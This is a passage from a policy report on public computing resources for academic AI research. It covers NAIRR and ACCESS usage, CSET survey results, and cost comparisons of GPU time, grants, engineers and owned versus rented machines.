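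The Canadian figures are more informative than a single total because they list GPUs and ordinary processors separately, and both were free. Applicants requested three times the supply of GPUs, but their requests for ordinary processors didn't exceed the supply by as much. The zero price alone therefore doesn't explain the demand for GPUs, which were scarcer than other kinds of computing. The competition didn't offer salaries or datasets, however, so it can't show whether GPUs were what applicants needed most.

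### Who uses national systems

ACCESS, the programme that replaced XSEDE, makes small requests easy. ACCESS (2026) asks for only an abstract to try out a machine, one page for a modest project, three pages for a medium-sized one and ten for the largest. It approves most requests within 24 hours. Researchers at more than 2,000 institutions have used it.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that R1 universities, those with the highest level of research activity, still accounted for about 71 percent of the users of national systems from 2014 to 2023 and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures imply that the average R1 user received only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. The imbalance therefore exists mostly because so few people at other institutions use the systems, and giving each existing user there a larger share would hardly change it.

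R1 universities also employ a lot of researchers, so some imbalance is to be expected. But researchers elsewhere may not know what NAIRR offers. Government Technology reports that making researchers aware of its resources remains a challenge. It gives the example of a successful robot study at Middle Tennessee State University that needed more computing power than the campus had and got it from a centre in Pittsburgh.

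Requests to NAIRR have followed the same pattern so far. OpenMined reports that 69 percent came from R1 universities, 22 percent from other universities and colleges, and 5 percent from non-profit groups.

CSET warned in its survey report that giving researchers large-scale compute could worsen existing inequalities. The heaviest users were the most worried about getting enough, and they already know how to use big machines. If a government offers compute to everyone, they are likely to apply first and write the most convincing proposals. CSET's single survey can't show that this would happen, but the R1 figures make it plausible.

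Supporters of public compute can reply that CSET compares universities with each other, but the more serious gap is between universities and companies. Academics with four GPUs can't train large models or look closely at how training changes them. If no university can do this work, the public has to rely on the companies' own research into their products. By this argument, a subsidy that goes mainly to strong university groups is worthwhile even though it leaves smaller colleges further behind.

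Both arguments can be right, since a subsidy can narrow one gap while widening the other. A government that wants to narrow both gaps could set aside part of its GPU time for institutions that have rarely applied and send people to help them start. The pilot already has a separate category of start-up projects for people with little access to machines.

### What researchers asked the government for

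CSET's 2022 survey asked researchers which of five kinds of government help they would find useful. They could choose more than one.

| Kind of help | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Grant funding | 325 |
| Computing resources | 268 |
| Data | 238 |
| Technical staff | 148 |
| Guidelines, standards and frameworks | 124 |

At least half of the respondents chose compute, and it came ahead of data, although they said they had changed their plans more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. Gelles and colleagues suggest that compute is more flexible, since GPUs can run any experiment, while a government-chosen dataset may suit only a few projects. The low figure for technical staff may mean that researchers wanted to pick their own colleagues. Hiring researchers wasn't on the list, so respondents who wanted money for it had to choose grants.

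Eighty-five people also wrote comments, and 38 mentioned compute. Most of those 38 thought compute would be useful, and many described a large gap between universities and technology companies. Eight doubted that a compute-heavy approach was the right one. One wrote that "there's a ton of research that could be done on much smaller scales". Five doubted that a government could keep its machines accessible, well supported and modern.

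Others wanted the money to go to people. One asked for investments in "PEOPLE" that would last 30 to 40 years, instead of investments in hardware that would last three to five. Another complained that foreign students do excellent doctoral work in the United States and then struggle to stay. A supporter of grants argued that "government is generally bad at predicting what resources will be needed", so researchers should decide for themselves.

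A few comments were about the trouble of using public machines. One respondent explained that AI computing isn't standardised, so a group that moves its work to a new system needs technical staff to manage the change. Seventeen people discussed data, mostly the difficulty of finding cleaned, up-to-date datasets.

People who write comments tend to have strong views, so these numbers don't show how common each opinion is. The reasons are still useful because they reveal ways a programme could fail even if it bought plenty of GPUs.

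### Compute or cash

The survey report concluded that governments should combine compute with measures to develop talent, rather than treat it as an all-purpose way to promote AI research. In The Hill, Musser suggested training programmes, more places for skilled immigrants, and money for subjects that companies neglect, such as AI safety. He thought it would be a missed opportunity to copy the language-model research that industry was already doing.

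Cash lets each laboratory spend on what it knows it lacks. A laboratory with idle GPUs can hire an engineer, and one with a long queue can rent more GPUs. If an agency instead gives everyone GPU time, it will help the laboratory with the queue but do little for the one with idle GPUs.

Researchers with cash can't always get the GPUs they need, as the shortages and price rises of 2026 showed. A researcher promised 10,000 GPU-hours still gets 10,000 if the price goes up. An agency can also buy computing time in bulk and accept donations of it, such as Voltage Park's, from companies that might not give cash.

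Grants have also become harder to win. NSF funded 19 percent of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26 percent, and made about a fifth fewer new grants. If money for GPUs came out of the grants budget, some researchers would get free computing but have nobody to use it. The pilot partly avoids this because its research users generally have funding from one of 11 agencies or a foundation, so they are more likely to employ someone who can run the experiments.

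An agency could also let successful applicants choose between GPU time and a somewhat smaller sum of money. That would help both laboratories that need compute and those that need money for other things, and their choices would show how many researchers are limited by compute. The drawbacks are that cash would attract more applicants and that the agency couldn't fund it with donated GPU-hours.

### Many small allocations or a few large ones

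The case for small allocations is that most researchers need only a few GPUs and benefit most from the first ones. If the citation results from Chen and colleagues reflected cause and effect, sharing 36 extra GPUs among nine groups that had four each would raise their combined citation rank nearly three times as much as giving all 36 to one group. Small awards also spread the risk, since nobody knows in advance which projects will be important.

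However, some research cannot be done in small pieces. The task force wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters. Training such a model on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 112 million H100-hours at 30 percent utilisation. This would cost about $225 million at $2 per GPU-hour, nearly a third of one of the plan's $750 million rounds, and would take about 48 years on Utah's machine.

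Training a public model would be much cheaper with a mixture-of-experts design like that of DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run took only 2.79 million GPU-hours. A government could afford such a project, even including the experiments that come before the final run.

A large allocation of computing power benefits more people when its recipients share what they produce. If one group trains a model and publishes only a paper, that paper is all other researchers get for going without those GPUs. If the group also releases the model, its training data and copies of it saved during training, hundreds of other groups can study them on small machines. Most academic papers on large models already study models that companies chose to release.

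Shared access to a running model can do something similar. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, lets researchers examine and alter the internal calculations of very large models that they couldn't run themselves. One large installation serves many small users, and none of them has to train the models again.

NSF expects to need both approaches. According to its review of the pilot's first year, researchers wanted allocations of many sizes, and groups might have to form consortia for the largest ones. NSF is also spending about $457 million on the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which will serve all the sciences and should open in fiscal year 2027.

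### Machines or people

Hardware is easy to count, and a government can buy it in one year without committing to ten years of salaries. For a group that knows what to run, a GPU is also more useful than a training course. But OpenMined's *Two Years In* concludes that listing resources on a website is not enough, and that researchers need training and practical help. OpenMined provides such help itself, so it isn't neutral, but NSF also found a "significant appetite" for workshops.

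Skilled staff can get more computing out of the same machines. Suppose an agency with $10 million spends $2 million on engineers and $8 million on GPUs. It gets more computing than it would by spending everything on GPUs if the engineers raise the useful work done per GPU-hour by more than 25 percent. That is a modest gain, since raising utilisation from 20 percent, the average for training on NVIDIA's own large clusters, to 30 percent would mean 50 percent more work.

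Hiring an engineer for each group would be wasteful, though. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and increases the output of a group's GPUs by half. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra output covers the salary only if the group runs about 23 GPUs day and night. A group with four GPUs can't justify that, but a shared team can help dozens of such groups. The University of Utah's computing centre has 45 staff, students and interns for more than 2,000 users.

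Coding agents may change this calculation, since they can already do part of an engineer's job. They are less likely to replace the people who tell biologists about free GPUs and help them apply.

### Buying or renting

The cost of a government-owned machine doesn't change with rental prices. If Utah's 264 GPUs ran all day for five years, the $50 million would buy about 11.6 million GPU-hours at $4.32 each. Judging by SpaceX's discounted offer, the market price for renting an H200 was roughly $6.50 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, Utah's machine is cheaper than renting if its GPUs are busy at least two-thirds of the time. The break-even level is probably lower, because the $50 million also seems to cover storage and user support.

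A change in prices could easily reverse this. At January 2026 prices, renting would probably have been cheaper. Ownership also ties a programme to ageing chips. If GPUs keep improving at their recent rate, each of Utah's will do about a tenth as much work per hour as a new one by the end of the five years. The pilot's early dependence on Summit, which was near the end of its life, shows how quickly capacity can disappear when nobody has paid for a replacement.

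Renting computing power lets an agency adjust capacity to demand and switch to newer chips. But it works worst in a shortage, when researchers need it most, because the agency has to compete with AI companies that sign multi-year contracts. Donated cloud time has a similar weakness, since a company gives up more income by donating GPUs when prices are high.

A sensible division is to buy enough machines for researchers' year-round work and rent more for large, short jobs. This matches what physicists and mathematicians requested in their community paper on AI. The agency could also sign rental contracts of different lengths so that they don't all come up for renewal during a shortage.

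### What $10 million buys

The table compares several ways of spending $10 million. It uses H100 rental prices from January and October 2026, and the cost of buying is scaled from Utah's. Engineers are assumed to cost $200,000 a year, including benefits. The grant sizes are based on spending by Antypas's office, which made about 380 awards totaling $249 million in the 2025 financial year, according to NSF (2026). The average award was $655,000, but without a few large agreements it could be as low as $384,000.

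| Use of $10 million | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Renting H100s at $2.60 an hour | 3.8 million GPU-hours: four GPUs all year for 110 groups |
| Renting H100s at $3.53 an hour | 2.8 million GPU-hours: four GPUs all year for 81 groups |
| Buying a machine like Utah's | 53 H200s for five years |
| Engineers | 10 people for five years |
| Grants | 15 to 26 awards |

Twenty-nine of the 110 groups lost GPUs solely because rental prices rose. The 2.8 million GPU-hours would be just enough for one training run like DeepSeek V3's, with none left for experiments.

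To decide between these uses, the agency has to know what limits the groups it wants to help. For the two invented laboratories from the start of the report, $100,000 spent on an engineer's time gives laboratory A three extra studies a year and laboratory B one. Spent on GPU time, it gives A one and B four. Suppose the agency gives $100,000 to each of 100 laboratories, $10 million in total, and 20 of them are like B, which is close to the share of CSET's respondents who would have bought compute first.

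| What the agency gives | Extra studies if 20 laboratories are like B | Extra studies if 60 are like B |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time for everyone | 160 | 280 |
| Engineers for everyone | 260 | 180 |
| Whichever each laboratory prefers | 320 | 360 |

Giving every laboratory GPU time works better than giving them all engineers only if more than 40 of the 100 laboratories are like B. The answers to CSET's survey suggest that the share across US AI research was well below 40% in 2022. It could be well above 40% in a programme only for academics who train large models, and it may have risen everywhere since coding agents took over some of the programming. Letting each laboratory choose between GPU time and engineers gives the best result in both columns, and the agency doesn't need to know the share in advance.
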